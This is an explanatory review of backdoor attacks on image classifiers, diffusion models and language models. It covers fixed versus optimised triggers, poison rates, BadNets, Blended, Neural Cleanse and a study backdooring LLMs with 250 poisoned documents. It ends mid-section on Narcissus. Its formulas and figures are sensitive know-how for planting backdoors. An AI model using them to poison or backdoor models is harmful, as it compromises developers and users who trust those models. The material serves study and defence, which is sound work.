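# Trigger optimisation in backdoor attacks, from fixed patches to diffusion models

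## Backdoors, triggers and how diffusion models generate images

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model so that it appears only when the input carries a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model works normally on all other inputs. For example, a backdoored classifier of animal photographs might get cats and dogs right in every test its owner runs, but output "frog" whenever four particular pixels in the corner are white. The output the attacker wants is called the target, which is a class for a classifier and an image for a generator.

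The first attacks on image classifiers, such as BadNets in 2017, used fixed triggers, which are patterns chosen by hand and never adjusted to the model or the data. Later attackers computed the pattern by minimising a loss, a number that measures how far the model's behaviour is from what the attacker wants. This procedure is called trigger optimisation, and it produces a learned trigger. Researchers developed it on classifiers, extended it to models that match images with text, and have recently tried it on diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image by removing noise in many steps. Attackers optimise triggers partly for stealth and partly for efficiency. Truong and Le (2026), in *TooBad*, report that two arbitrary triggers can give very different results in a diffusion model under identical training, and that some triggers reach the same success in far fewer passes over the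 data.

### Backdoors, adversarial examples and other poisoning

People often confuse backdoors with adversarial examples, since both involve a small pattern δ added to an input. Write f_θ for a model with weights θ. To make an adversarial example, the attacker keeps θ fixed and exploits a weakness already in the model by finding a δ such that f_θ(x + δ) is wrong for some input x. To plant a backdoor, the attacker changes θ so that f_θ(x) stays correct but f_θ(x + δ) is the attacker's chosen output for almost any x.

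The attacker therefore has to get the pattern into training, and someone has to put it into the input again later. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the test data. An attacker who controls the training code can also use it to introduce the pattern.

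Backdoor triggers can be hard to distinguish from adversarial perturbations. A universal adversarial perturbation is a single small pattern that makes an unaltered classifier err on most inputs, so it looks a lot like a trigger. A defender who finds such a pattern can't conclude from it alone that anyone tampered with the weights. Some learned triggers start as patterns that already push a clean model towards the output the attacker wants, and they become backdoor triggers only when the attacker trains the model to respond to them.

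Attackers usually install a backdoor by poisoning, which means altering the training data, but poisoning has other uses. An attacker may just want the model to perform badly. Vassilev and colleagues class this as an availability attack, in which the corrupted data degrade the service for everyone, without a trigger. The model's owner has a fair chance of noticing, because accuracy on held-out test data drops. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants errors on a few specific inputs, again without a trigger. A good backdoor leaves held-out accuracy about the same, so ordinary testing misses it.

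### What the attacker controls

The weakest attacker can only add training data. They put images on the web or submit them to a shared collection, and hope that a developer trains on them. They cannot choose the loss or the length of training. Sometimes they cannot choose the labels either, and attacks that work under this restriction are called "clean-label" in the taxonomy.

An attacker who controls training can do much more, because they can change the data, the loss and the code together. The attacker could be an employee, or an outside firm that a company pays to fine-tune a model (continue training it on new data).

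An attacker who publishes a finished model has the same freedom, with no client watching. In *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models*, Li, Ma and Cheng (2024) describe an attacker who trains or fine-tunes a model and releases it for users to download. The user has full access to the weights and some clean data to test the model's performance. Truong and Le assume much the same, with the model published on Hugging Face or GitHub, and state that all earlier attacks on the diffusion model itself (as opposed to an attached text encoder) fit this scenario. According to Li and colleagues, the attacker's two goals are specificity (the trigger reliably produces the target) and utility (the model otherwise generates images as well as a clean one).

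Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows about the victim's model, which is separate from what the attacker controls. In a white-box attack they have the model's weights and architecture, and in a black-box attack they see only its outputs. Diffusion models allow an intermediate case, in which the attacker can read the half-finished images at each step but not the weights. *Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of threats to these models, calls this grey-box. An attacker without the victim's weights can optimise a trigger against a surrogate, a model they do have, and hope that the trigger also works on the victim's model. Truong and Le include a version of this with an auxiliary diffusion model.

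### Poison rate and attack success rate

The poison rate is the share of the training data that the attacker has altered. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images, so an attacker who alters 250 of them has a poison rate of 0.5%. A rate of 5% means altering 2,500 images, and 10%, which Truong and Le give as the typical requirement of earlier attacks on diffusion models, means altering 5,000. When the attacker only fine-tunes an existing model, the rate refers only to the fine-tuning data.

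The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that yield the target. If an evaluator adds the trigger to 10,000 new inputs after training and 9,300 of them yield the target, the ASR is 93%. The ASR means little without a second test on inputs that lack the trigger, because a model that always outputs the target would score 100%.

A low poison rate matters more to some attackers than to others. For someone who can only contribute data, it decides whether the attack is possible at all, because 5,000 poisoned images in a dataset of 50,000 are hard to add unnoticed. A publisher who runs the training can pick any rate. Truong and Le argue for low rates partly because attackers can usually poison only a small fraction of the data, but this doesn't fit well with their own threat model, in which the attacker does the fine-tuning. Their stronger argument is that heavy poisoning and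 long training tend to damage the model's normal output and make the backdoor easier to detect, so even an attacker with full control has reasons to limit both.

### Measuring a generated image

An attack on a classifier succeeds if the predicted class is the target. A generator outputs an image, which may resemble the target more or less closely. Truong and Le count an attack as successful when the distance between the output and the target is below a threshold. A generator's attack success rate (ASR) therefore depends on the threshold, so a 90% ASR in one paper may not be comparable to 90% in another. For this reason, papers usually also report measures of similarity.

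Mean squared error (MSE) is the average, over all pixels, of the squared difference between the generated image and the target. A lower MSE is better for the attacker, and zero means an exact copy. On pixel values between 0 and 1, an MSE of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of a tenth of the full range. Rescaling the pixel values to run from −1 to 1 quadruples the MSE for the same two images.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images patch by patch in brightness, contrast and the way pixel values vary together. For patches a and b with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_ab, it is

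SSIM = (2μ_a μ_b + c₁)(2σ_ab + c₂) / ((μ_a² + μ_b² + c₁)(σ_a² + σ_b² + c₂)),

where c₁ and c₂ are small constants that keep the fraction stable. Identical images score 1, so the attacker wants a high value.

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) serves a different purpose. It measures whether the model still generates good images when there is no trigger, and it compares two sets of images, not two individual ones. The evaluator runs both sets through Inception, an image classifier, takes the internal features, fits a normal distribution to each set, and computes

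FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

from the two means and covariance matrices. Lower is better, both for an honest user and for an attacker who wants to stay hidden. *BackdoorDM* (2025), a benchmark for backdoors in diffusion models, accordingly files ASR and MSE under specificity and FID under utility.

Chou, Chen and Ho (2022) tested BadDiffusion, the attack they introduced in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, with a grey box as the trigger and a picture of a hat as the target. When they fine-tuned an existing model at a poison rate of 5%, the attack mostly failed, with an MSE of 0.158 and an SSIM of 0.312. At 20% the MSE was about 0.00001 and the SSIM 1.00, so the model reproduced the hat almost perfectly. FID rose only slightly, from 8.53 at 5% to 8.89 at 20%, and reached 10.25 at 50%. For another target, which they label "Corner", FID doubled from 9.92 at 5% to 20.10 at 50%.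 When they trained a model from scratch, the hat attack worked at 5%, but FID was 18.01. The poison rate an attack needs therefore depends on the target and the training procedure.

MSE and SSIM can also mislead. In Truong and Le's comparison, two older attacks failed completely at most poison rates below 5%, and the models produced black images with stray artefacts. These images had abnormally low MSE and high SSIM, and Truong and Le removed the values from their results as invalid. Both measures average over the whole picture, so an empty image can score as close to a target with large plain areas. Without the ASR or the images, a reader could mistake a failed attack for a fairly good one.

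Most of the published results come from two datasets, CIFAR-10 and CelebA-HQ (celebrity portraits at 256 × 256 pixels). *UIBDiffusion* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) follows earlier attacks in using both. The images in these datasets are small by the standards of commercial generators.

### The forward process and training

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. The developer adds known amounts of noise to real images and trains a neural network to predict the added noise. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) presented the version that most later work builds on, usually abbreviated DDPM.

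Let x_0 be an image with its pixel values scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The forward process adds a little Gaussian noise at each of T steps:

x_t = √(1 − β_t) x_{t−1} + √β_t ε,

where ε is an array of the same size as the image whose entries are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The numbers β_t set how much noise enters at each step. Ho and colleagues used T = 1,000 and let β_t rise evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02. Nothing in this process is learned.

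There is a shortcut. A sum of Gaussian noises is again Gaussian, so one can jump from the clean image to any step at once. With ᾱ_t for the product of all the factors (1 − β_s) up to step t,

x_t = √ᾱ_t x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε.

The first term is what remains of the image and the second is the noise. Under the schedule just given, the weights at step 100 are about 0.95 on the image and 0.32 on the noise. By step 500 they are 0.28 and 0.96. At step 1,000 the image's weight is roughly 0.006, and x_T is practically pure noise.

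The network, written ε_θ(x_t, t), receives a noisy image and the step number and outputs a guess at the noise. One network serves all steps. In each round of training the developer draws an image x_0, a step t at random between 1 and T, and a fresh ε. The shortcut formula gives x_t, and gradient descent then adjusts the weights θ to reduce

‖ε − ε_θ(√ᾱ_t x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε, t)‖².

Training thus evaluates the network once for each example in a round, at one step, and never runs the chain from noise to finished image.

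This training loop also explains why access matters so much for diffusion models. The training program draws ε itself, so someone who only contributes images cannot influence it. Attacks that put a trigger into the noise alter the forward process as well as the data, so the attacker has to control training.

### Sampling with DDPM and DDIM

To generate an image, the user starts with pure noise x_T and works backwards. The rule for doing this is the sampler. At step t the network's guess at the noise yields a guess at the clean image, by rearranging the shortcut formula:

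x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √ᾱ_t.

Early on this guess is poor, since x_t contains almost nothing but noise. The sampler therefore does not jump to x̂_0. It moves to a slightly less noisy image and asks the network again:

x_{t−1} = √ᾱ_{t−1} x̂_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_{t−1} − σ_t²) ε_θ(x_t, t) + σ_t z.

Here z is new random noise and σ_t sets its strength. *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (Song, Meng and Ermon, 2020) introduced this general form. One positive choice of σ_t gives the DDPM sampler, which adds new noise at every step except the last. Setting σ_t = 0 removes the last term and gives the DDIM sampler, which is deterministic, so the same network and the same x_T always produce the same image.

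Switching from one to the other requires no retraining. The training loss depends only on how x_t relates to x_0 at each step, not on how successive steps relate to each other, so one trained network is compatible with many different chains. For the same reason, the sampler can skip steps. A network trained on 1,000 noise levels can generate with a subsequence of 50, or even 10. The number of training steps and the number of sampling steps are separate quantities that are easy to confuse when reading these papers.

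Shortening the sampling process saves a lot of time. Song and colleagues estimated that generating 50,000 CIFAR-10-sized images with a 1,000-step DDPM takes about 20 hours on one Nvidia 2080 Ti graphics card. A generative adversarial network, an older type of generator that makes an image in a single pass, takes less than a minute. They also measured how much image quality is lost by shortening the process, using the same trained CIFAR-10 model for every test. The values are FID scores, where lower is better.

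| Sampler | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM | 13.36 | 6.84 | 4.67 | 4.16 | 4.04 |
| DDPM | 41.07 | 18.36 | 8.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| DDPM with larger noise variance | 367.43 | 133.37 | 32.72 | 9.99 | 3.17 |

The last row is the setting that Ho and colleagues used for CIFAR-10. It is the best of all at 1,000 steps and useless at 10. DDIM loses little down to 50 steps, which is why many people use it when they need speed. (FID also depends on the reference images. Ho and colleagues report 3.17 against the training set, and 5.24 for the same model against the test set.)

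Song and colleagues also found that when they fixed the starting noise and varied the number of DDIM steps, the images kept most of their high-level features, and 20 steps often gave nearly the same picture as 1,000. The starting noise therefore acts as a kind of code for the image, which makes it relevant to triggers. With DDPM, the same starting noise leads to widely differing images because the noise added during generation also shapes the result.

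The attack literature also covers two kinds of model related to DDPM. Noise conditional score networks (NCSN), the best-known score-based models, learn which direction to move an image in to make it more probable, at many noise levels. They generate images by taking small steps in that direction, adding a little noise each time. Latent diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, run the diffusion on a compressed version of the image, then use a decoder to turn the result back into pixels.

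### Where the trigger goes

An unconditional diffusion model takes no text or other instruction, so its only input is the starting noise. The attacker therefore adds the trigger δ to the noise ε, and generation starts from ε + δ. With DDIM, the final image is a fixed function of that sum. A 1,000-step DDPM makes another 999 random draws during generation, and the trigger has to work despite them. If a model also takes a text prompt or an image to edit, the attacker can put the trigger there instead. Li and colleagues, for example, hide one in the image that the user wants to edit.

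A trigger in the starting noise is hard to use in practice because the generating program normally draws that noise itself. The backdoor stays dormant unless someone can set or alter the noise. An attacker who runs the model on their own computer gains nothing from the trigger, as they already have the target image. The danger is more realistic where a service accepts noise from outside, or where the attacker has also tampered with the software around the model. A trigger in an image to be edited is easier to deliver, because users often get such images from other people. Li and colleagues also propose using this second kind of trigger legitimately, as a watermark. An owner who suspects that somebody has copied a model can apply the trigger and see whether the model produces the target.

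## Fixed triggers: BadNets and Blended

### BadNets

The simplest way to plant a backdoor is to paste a small patch onto some training images and change their labels to the target class. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) studies this attack on a customer who pays someone else to train a classifier or downloads a trained one. The customer accepts the model if it is accurate enough on held-out images. The attacker can change anything about the training, as long as the finished model has the architecture the customer asked for.

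The first experiment in BadNets used MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The trigger was either one bright pixel or a small group of them in the bottom right corner. This corner is always dark in ordinary images, so no digit would set off the backdoor by accident. BadNets added triggered copies of some training images, with wrong labels, and trained the usual network on the enlarged set. The one-pixel attack was tested on all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. In the worst case, 0.09% of triggered images failed to get the attacker's label, and the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. In a harder version, each triggered digit had to be classified as the next one up, so that a 3 became a 4. This worked on more than 99% of triggered images. The attack still succeeded when triggered images were only 10% of the training set.

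The second experiment used 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs in three classes. The trigger was a picture about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of the sign, and the attacker wanted the model to classify stop signs with this trigger as speed-limit signs.

| Trigger | Stop signs classified as speed limits | Average accuracy on clean signs |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | – | 90.0% |
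| Yellow square | 90.3% | 89.3% |
| Bomb | 94.2% | 87.1% |
| Flower | 93.7% | 90.2% |

Gu and colleagues report that the backdoor lowers accuracy on clean images by less than 1%. This is true for the square and flower triggers, but with the bomb trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a customer who checked each class might well notice. The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model labelled the sign a speed limit with 95% confidence.

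Finally, BadNets tested whether the backdoor survives when a user adapts the model to Swedish signs by retraining its last layers on clean data. The adapted model got 74.9% of clean signs and 61.6% of triggered ones right, whereas a model adapted from a clean original got 72.7% and 70.2%. Multiplying by 20 the input weights of the neurons that respond to the trigger, before the user received the model, lowered accuracy to 45.1% on triggered signs and 68.3% on clean ones. The test measured only the loss of accuracy and did not require a particular wrong class.

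### Why an arbitrary pattern works

The network learns to connect a single pixel with the digit 4, although the two are unrelated, because training reduces the loss on whatever the data contain. Suppose some of the training images carry a white patch and all of these are labelled "frog". A patched photograph of a cat still shows the ears and fur that the network learns to associate with "cat" from thousands of clean photographs. The network can fit both sets of images only if it detects the patch and gives it more weight than everything else. The patch is an unusually good predictive feature because every training image that has it carries the same label. The pattern only has to be detectable by the network and rare in ordinary images.

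Gu and colleagues found traces of this in their models. Some filters in the first layer of the digit network responded specifically to the trigger. The traffic-sign network had no such filters, but three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer were active only when the trigger was present. Signs and their triggers appear in the photographs at many sizes and angles, so Gu and colleagues suggest that the network builds its trigger detector over several layers, as it does for other complex shapes.

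### Blended

BadNets assumes an attacker who runs the training. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, considered a much weaker one, who can add a few images to the training set but has seen neither the model nor the rest of the data. Someone might look through the images, so the trigger should be hard to see. In the attack now known as Blended, the attacker mixes a faint pattern into the whole picture:

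x′ = (1 − α)x + αk,

where x is the original image, k is a pattern of the same size, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the pattern shows. Take one pixel with a brightness of 100, on a scale from 0 to 255, and suppose the pattern has a value of 250 at that point. With α = 0.2 the new value is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 250 = 130. With α = 0.02 it is 98 + 5 = 103, a change that few people would see.

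The attacker can use one value of α to poison the training images and another to trigger the backdoor later. A faint pattern is safer in the training images, where a curator might find it, but a stronger pattern works better when triggering the backdoor.

Chen and colleagues tested this on a face-recognition model, using about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. They counted an attack as successful only if the model named the target person with a probability above 0.85. When they added 115 images blended with a Hello Kitty cartoon at α = 0.02 to the training data, the ASR was 37% with the cartoon at α = 0.1 in the test and 83% at α = 0.2. When they instead added 115 images blended with random noise at α = 0.2, the ASR was 54% with the noise at α = 0.2 in the test and 97% at α = 0.5. Accuracy on clean faces stayed close to the clean model's 97.83%.

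The paper is better known for its claim that around 50 poisoned images are enough. That number comes from a variant in which the pattern is a pair of glasses placed on the face rather than an image-wide pattern. With purple sunglasses, blended at α = 0.2 in training and fully opaque in the test, 57 poisoned images, about 0.01% of the data, gave an ASR above 90%. With large black-framed glasses, the same number gave 7.25%, and the attacker needed about ten times as many to match the sunglasses. Chen and colleagues suggest that sunglasses are easier to learn because they cover more of the face. At 577 images, every pair of glasses they tried passed 90%.

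An arbitrary pattern can therefore work, but the choice of pattern matters a lot when the attacker has few images. Chen and colleagues picked the glasses for their trigger from the internet more or less at random, whereas trigger optimisation searches for an effective pattern.

### Visibility, poisoned samples, labels and augmentation

Researchers who moved on to learned triggers gave several reasons for abandoning fixed ones, most often that people can see them. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025), citing earlier work, describes BadNets patches as easy for both humans and algorithms to detect. A white square is visible to anyone who looks, but this objection assumes that someone will, and how often that happens depends on the attack. If the attacker runs the training, the customer never sees the poisoned images, and the patch is exposed only when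 someone uses it to trigger the backdoor.

A fixed trigger doesn't have to be conspicuous, as Blended shows. However, Chen and colleagues support their claim that the pattern is hard to notice with example images rather than a test on human observers. An invisible trigger may also be easy to find by other means. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) compares ten attacks, including BadNets and Blended, and finds that attacks with imperceptible triggers can leave evidence in the model's internal features or weights.

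The number of poisoned samples a fixed trigger needs varies widely, so another complaint, that fixed triggers need too many, does not hold in general. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues poisoned 10% to 20% of the training data to bring BadNets above 95% ASR on four tasks. The sunglasses trigger needed a thousandth of that share. The tasks and models differ, so the two figures can't be compared directly. A badly chosen fixed trigger can still need ten times as many samples as a good one.

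Both attacks also leave wrong labels in the data. A person checking the training set may miss a faint pattern but would quickly notice a stop sign labelled as a speed limit. This is plausible but, like the point about visibility, depends on how carefully people check. Chen and colleagues considered the simpler test of counting the images under each label and looking for a class that has grown. They argue that it would fail on their data because some people already had far more photographs than others.

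Clean-label attacks avoid wrong labels. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, used one without a trigger to make a classifier mislabel a particular test image. The choice of labels is separate from the choice of trigger, so an attacker who optimises the trigger but still relabels the images leaves wrong labels as evidence, as BadNets does.

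The weakest of these objections concerns image augmentation. Developers often crop, flip or rotate their training images at random to get more variety from the same data. A crop could remove a patch in the corner, and a flip would move it to the other side. The experiments do not isolate this effect, so it remains an assumption, and they contain some evidence against it. Gu and colleagues' triggers worked on signs of many sizes and at many angles. Chen and colleagues photographed five people in real glasses from five directions each, and even some photographs that showed little more than the side of the glasses activated the backdoor. With 40 poisoned images, the sunglasses worked in every photograph of two of the five people, but for the others the ASR stayed below 100% even with 200. A crop also can't completely remove a Blended pattern, because the pattern covers the whole picture.

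### Recovery by Neural Cleanse

The best-measured objection to fixed patches is that a defender can reconstruct them from the model. A backdoor creates a shortcut, in that changing a few pixels is enough to turn any image into the target class, while reaching any other class takes a much larger change. Wang and colleagues search for this shortcut. For each class y, they look for a pattern Δ and a mask m, whose values between 0 and 1 set how far the pattern replaces each pixel:

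x′ = (1 − m)x + mΔ.

They choose m and Δ to minimise

ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ‖m‖₁

over a set of clean images. The first term is small when the model f assigns the altered images to class y. The second is the sum of all the mask's values, so it favours small triggers, and λ sets the balance between the two. This gives one candidate trigger per class. If one of them is much smaller than the rest, that class is probably the attacker's target. To decide what counts as much smaller, Wang and colleagues take the distance from the median size, divide it by the typical distance from the median (scaled by 1.4826), and flag anything above 2.

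Wang and colleagues tried this on six backdoored models, four of which had a BadNets white square covering about 1% of the image. All six scored above 3, and clean versions of the same models scored below 2. In one of the face-recognition models, the method also wrongly flagged 23 of the 1,283 classes. The recovered BadNets triggers appeared in the correct corner and were usually about the right size. For traffic signs, the original trigger covered 16 pixels and the recovered trigger's mask summed to 14.7. They then retrained each model briefly on images that carried the recovered trigger with correct labels. In the four BadNets models, the ASR of the original trigger fell from at least 97% to at most 6.7%.

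The method depends on the trigger being small. On traffic-sign images of 32 × 32 pixels, white squares larger than 14 × 14 escaped detection. Planting separate backdoors for more than eight of the 43 classes also hid them, because small triggers were then no longer unusual. In the notation above, a Blended trigger corresponds to a mask with the value α at every pixel. At α = 0.2, the mask on a 32 × 32 image sums to about 205, compared with 196 for the 14 × 14 square, which would make it slightly too large to detect. Wang and colleagues did not test a Blended trigger, though, and the search might find a smaller pattern that activates the same backdoor.

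Learned triggers did not clearly do better in these tests. The other two of the six models were backdoored with the Trojan attack, which optimises the trigger to excite chosen neurons. Neural Cleanse flagged both, but the triggers it recovered looked quite different from the originals, which made one of the repairs less effective. When Wang and colleagues disabled 30% of the neurons in a layer near the output, the original trigger still worked 87.3% of the time in one Trojan model, and almost never in the traffic-sign BadNet. By contrast, ordinary fine-tuning on clean images reduced the ASR of the two Trojan models to 10.9% and 0%, but left all four BadNets above 93%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the way the Trojan attack retunes a few specific neurons, while BadNets training changes every layer. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the trigger itself, because there were only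 two Trojan models and their training method also differed.

A defender's search of this kind is called trigger inversion, and researchers have since adapted it to diffusion models.

### Fixed triggers in recent work

Researchers still use both attacks as standard tests. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) includes a sunflower patch and a Hello Kitty blend at α = 0.2 among its six attacks. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) uses a fainter blend, at α = 0.1, which the paper calls sufficient for a 100% ASR. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) describes 200 backdoored CIFAR-10 classifiers for each of three attacks, with a 3 × 3 patch for both BadNets and Blended. The early attacks on diffusion models also used fixed triggers, such as BadDiffusion's grey box. These papers are good evidence that fixed triggers still work on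 ordinary networks. They are weaker evidence of what a real attacker would choose, since researchers also pick these attacks because they are easy to reproduce, and the poison rates in *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* run from 5% to 50%.

*Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025) argues that fixed patterns remain the more realistic threat, because triggers that change with each input typically require the attacker to modify the training algorithm, whereas an insider with access to the data can plant a fixed one. This argument applies to only some learned triggers, since an attacker who optimises a single pattern in advance can stamp it on images as easily as a white square.

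A fair comparison of simple and learned triggers would hold the attacker's access and the number of poisoned images constant. The ten attacks in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* differ in access, poisoning limits and objective, and the paper explicitly warns against reading its results as a ranking of attack strength.

### The 250-document study

The largest experiment with a fixed trigger involved language models. In October 2025, the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text.

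The trigger was an unoptimised string, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets. According to Anthropic, each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens (words or parts of words). This was meant to teach the models to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 already means visibly damaged text.

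The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, it worked at every model size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack's success therefore depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data.

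In two other settings, Souly and colleagues again found that the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. In one, they continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The language-switching backdoor slowly weakened as training continued on clean text.

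If image models behave the same way, a poison rate measured on a small dataset overstates the rate an attacker needs on a large one. Chen and colleagues' result with 57 poisoned images among 600,000 is consistent with this, but a result from one dataset can't test it.

Anthropic notes that the result may not hold for larger models or for more complicated behaviour, such as writing insecure code. It also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any text into the training data, and that the number of documents matters less. The study provides a useful baseline for trigger optimisation, since an arbitrary word worked as a trigger with 250 documents but failed with 100. Souly and colleagues did not test an optimised trigger, which might have worked with fewer documents.

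## Learned triggers in image classification: what is optimised

Researchers use "trigger optimisation" for several different procedures. Truong and Le, for instance, cite three papers as examples of it in image classification. One searches for a colour shift, and another leaves the trigger as a random patch and optimises the poisoned training images. The third is about graphs (data made of linked nodes), not images.

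An attacker can optimise a single pattern for all images, a neural network that makes a new pattern for each image, or the poisoned training images. In the third case the trigger stays fixed, so the attack has no learned trigger, though later papers often cite it as if it did. The three methods also require different access and offer different benefits.

### A two-feature example

A small linear classifier shows why gradients are useful for finding a trigger. Suppose the classifier has two features, x₁ and x₂, and assigns an input to the target class when the score s = 4x₁ − x₂ − 1 is above zero. The input (0.2, 0.4) scores −0.6, so it falls in the other class. The attacker may change each feature by at most 0.15.

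The attacker uses the logistic loss, L = log(1 + e^(−s)), which falls as the score rises. Its gradient with respect to the input is

∇L = −(4, −1) / (1 + e^s),

which equals (−2.58, 0.65) at this input. To lower the loss, the attacker should therefore raise x₁ and lower x₂. Using the full allowance gives δ = (0.15, −0.15), which adds 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75 to the score. The new score is 0.15, and the input has crossed into the target class. No other pattern of this size does as well. The pattern (0.15, 0.15) adds only 0.45, and both patterns that lower x₁ reduce the score.

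The same δ is the best choice for every other input, because the input changes the gradient's length but not its direction. This δ moves any input with a score above −0.75 into the target class without changing the weights.

An input at (0.1, 0.3) scores −0.9, and the learned trigger raises this only to −0.15. An attacker who also poisons the training data can make up the small remaining difference. The pattern (−0.15, −0.15) would instead lower the score to −1.35, so training would have to change the model much more.

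The example works for two reasons. The loss is a direct function of the input, so one pass through the model gives the gradient. The attacker also only has to cross a class boundary, since any score above zero counts as success. In a deep network, however, the gradient's direction varies between images, so attackers average it over many images and take many small steps.

### The bi-level problem and alternating updates

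An attacker who controls training can choose the trigger and the weights together, but the best choice of each depends on the other. Write T_ξ(x) for the image x with the trigger applied, where ξ stands for whatever the attacker adjusts, such as the pixels of a pattern or the weights of a network that makes patterns. For a single target class t, Doan, Lao and colleagues (2021), in *LIRA*, state the problem as

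min over θ of Σᵢ [α L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ) + β L(f_θ(T_ξ*(xᵢ)), t)],

where ξ* = argmin over ξ of Σᵢ L(f_θ(T_ξ(xᵢ)), t),

and T_ξ(x) may differ from x by at most ε. The α term keeps the model accurate on clean images, and the β term makes it respond to the trigger. This is a bi-level problem because the search for the trigger sits inside the search for the weights. An exact solution would require a complete new search for the best trigger after every change to the weights.

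Attackers approximate the solution by alternating between training the model for some steps with the trigger fixed and improving the trigger with the model fixed. Doan and colleagues warn that switching after every step can slow the training or leave it stuck in a poor solution. LIRA therefore trains the classifier for a set number of steps against an unchanged trigger network, while updating a copy of that network against the changing classifier. The copy then replaces the original for the next round. After the last round, the attacker freezes the trigger network and trains only the classifier.

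Doan and colleagues compare this to training a generative adversarial network, in which two networks have opposite aims. The comparison is loose, since both updates here reduce the same backdoor loss. The conflict is between reducing that loss and keeping accuracy on clean images.

For an attacker who can only contribute data, the nesting is the other way round. The attacker chooses ξ first, and the victim's training then determines the weights:

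min over ξ of Σᵢ L(f_θ*(ξ)(T_ξ(xᵢ)), t),

where θ*(ξ) are the weights that the victim reaches by training on the clean and poisoned data. Testing a single trigger exactly would take a full training run on data that the attacker usually doesn't have. Attackers in this position optimise against a surrogate model, and often treat its weights as fixed.

### Optimising the pattern

The best-known early example is the Trojan attack, which Liu and colleagues published in 2018. The attacker searches for a pattern that activates chosen neurons in a trained model. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, explain that this search is meant to reduce the fine-tuning needed afterwards. Less is needed because the model already responds to the pattern.

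Trigger optimisation can also start from a universal adversarial perturbation, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced in 2017. This is a single perturbation δ that changes a classifier f's prediction on most images x, so that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), without changing any pixel by more than a limit ε. A targeted version makes the classifier predict a chosen class t, so that f(x + δ) = t. In the linear example, (0.15, −0.15) is a targeted universal perturbation. An attacker turns such a perturbation into a backdoor trigger by adding it to training images. UIBDiffusion applies this idea to diffusion models.

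Patterns of this kind usually cover the whole image. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, consider them less practical than a patch because the attacker has to alter many pixels to set off the backdoor. Putting a sticker on a traffic sign is much easier than adding faint noise to everything a camera sees.

#### Narcissus

In *Narcissus*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) designed a trigger pattern for an attacker who can only contribute correctly labelled images. Correct labels make a fixed trigger much less effective. If the attacker puts a white square on some frogs and labels them "frog", the model can already recognise the frogs without the square. On CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues had to poison about 70% of the target class before fixed triggers with correct labels exceeded 90% ASR. Accuracy on clean images of that class fell from 94% to about 85%,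 which a developer who checked each class would probably notice.

The Narcissus trigger solves

min over δ of Σ L(f_sur(x + δ), t), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where f_sur is a surrogate model and the sum runs over images x that already belong to the target class t. It may seem odd to push images towards a class they are already in. The attacker in this scenario has no images of the other classes, however, and Zeng and colleagues argue that this restriction helps. A direction that makes every frog look more frog-like points to the interior of the class. It depends mostly on what frogs have in common and less on where the model draws its boundaries, which the attacker doesn't know. The linear classifier is an extreme case, since an input on either side of the boundary gives the same direction.

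Zeng and colleagues compared the attack with BadNets and Blended on CIFAR-10, on PubFig (photographs of public figures), and on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of everyday objects and animals. They tested each fixed trigger once with wrong labels, as in the original attacks, and once with correct ones. The values are attack success rates.

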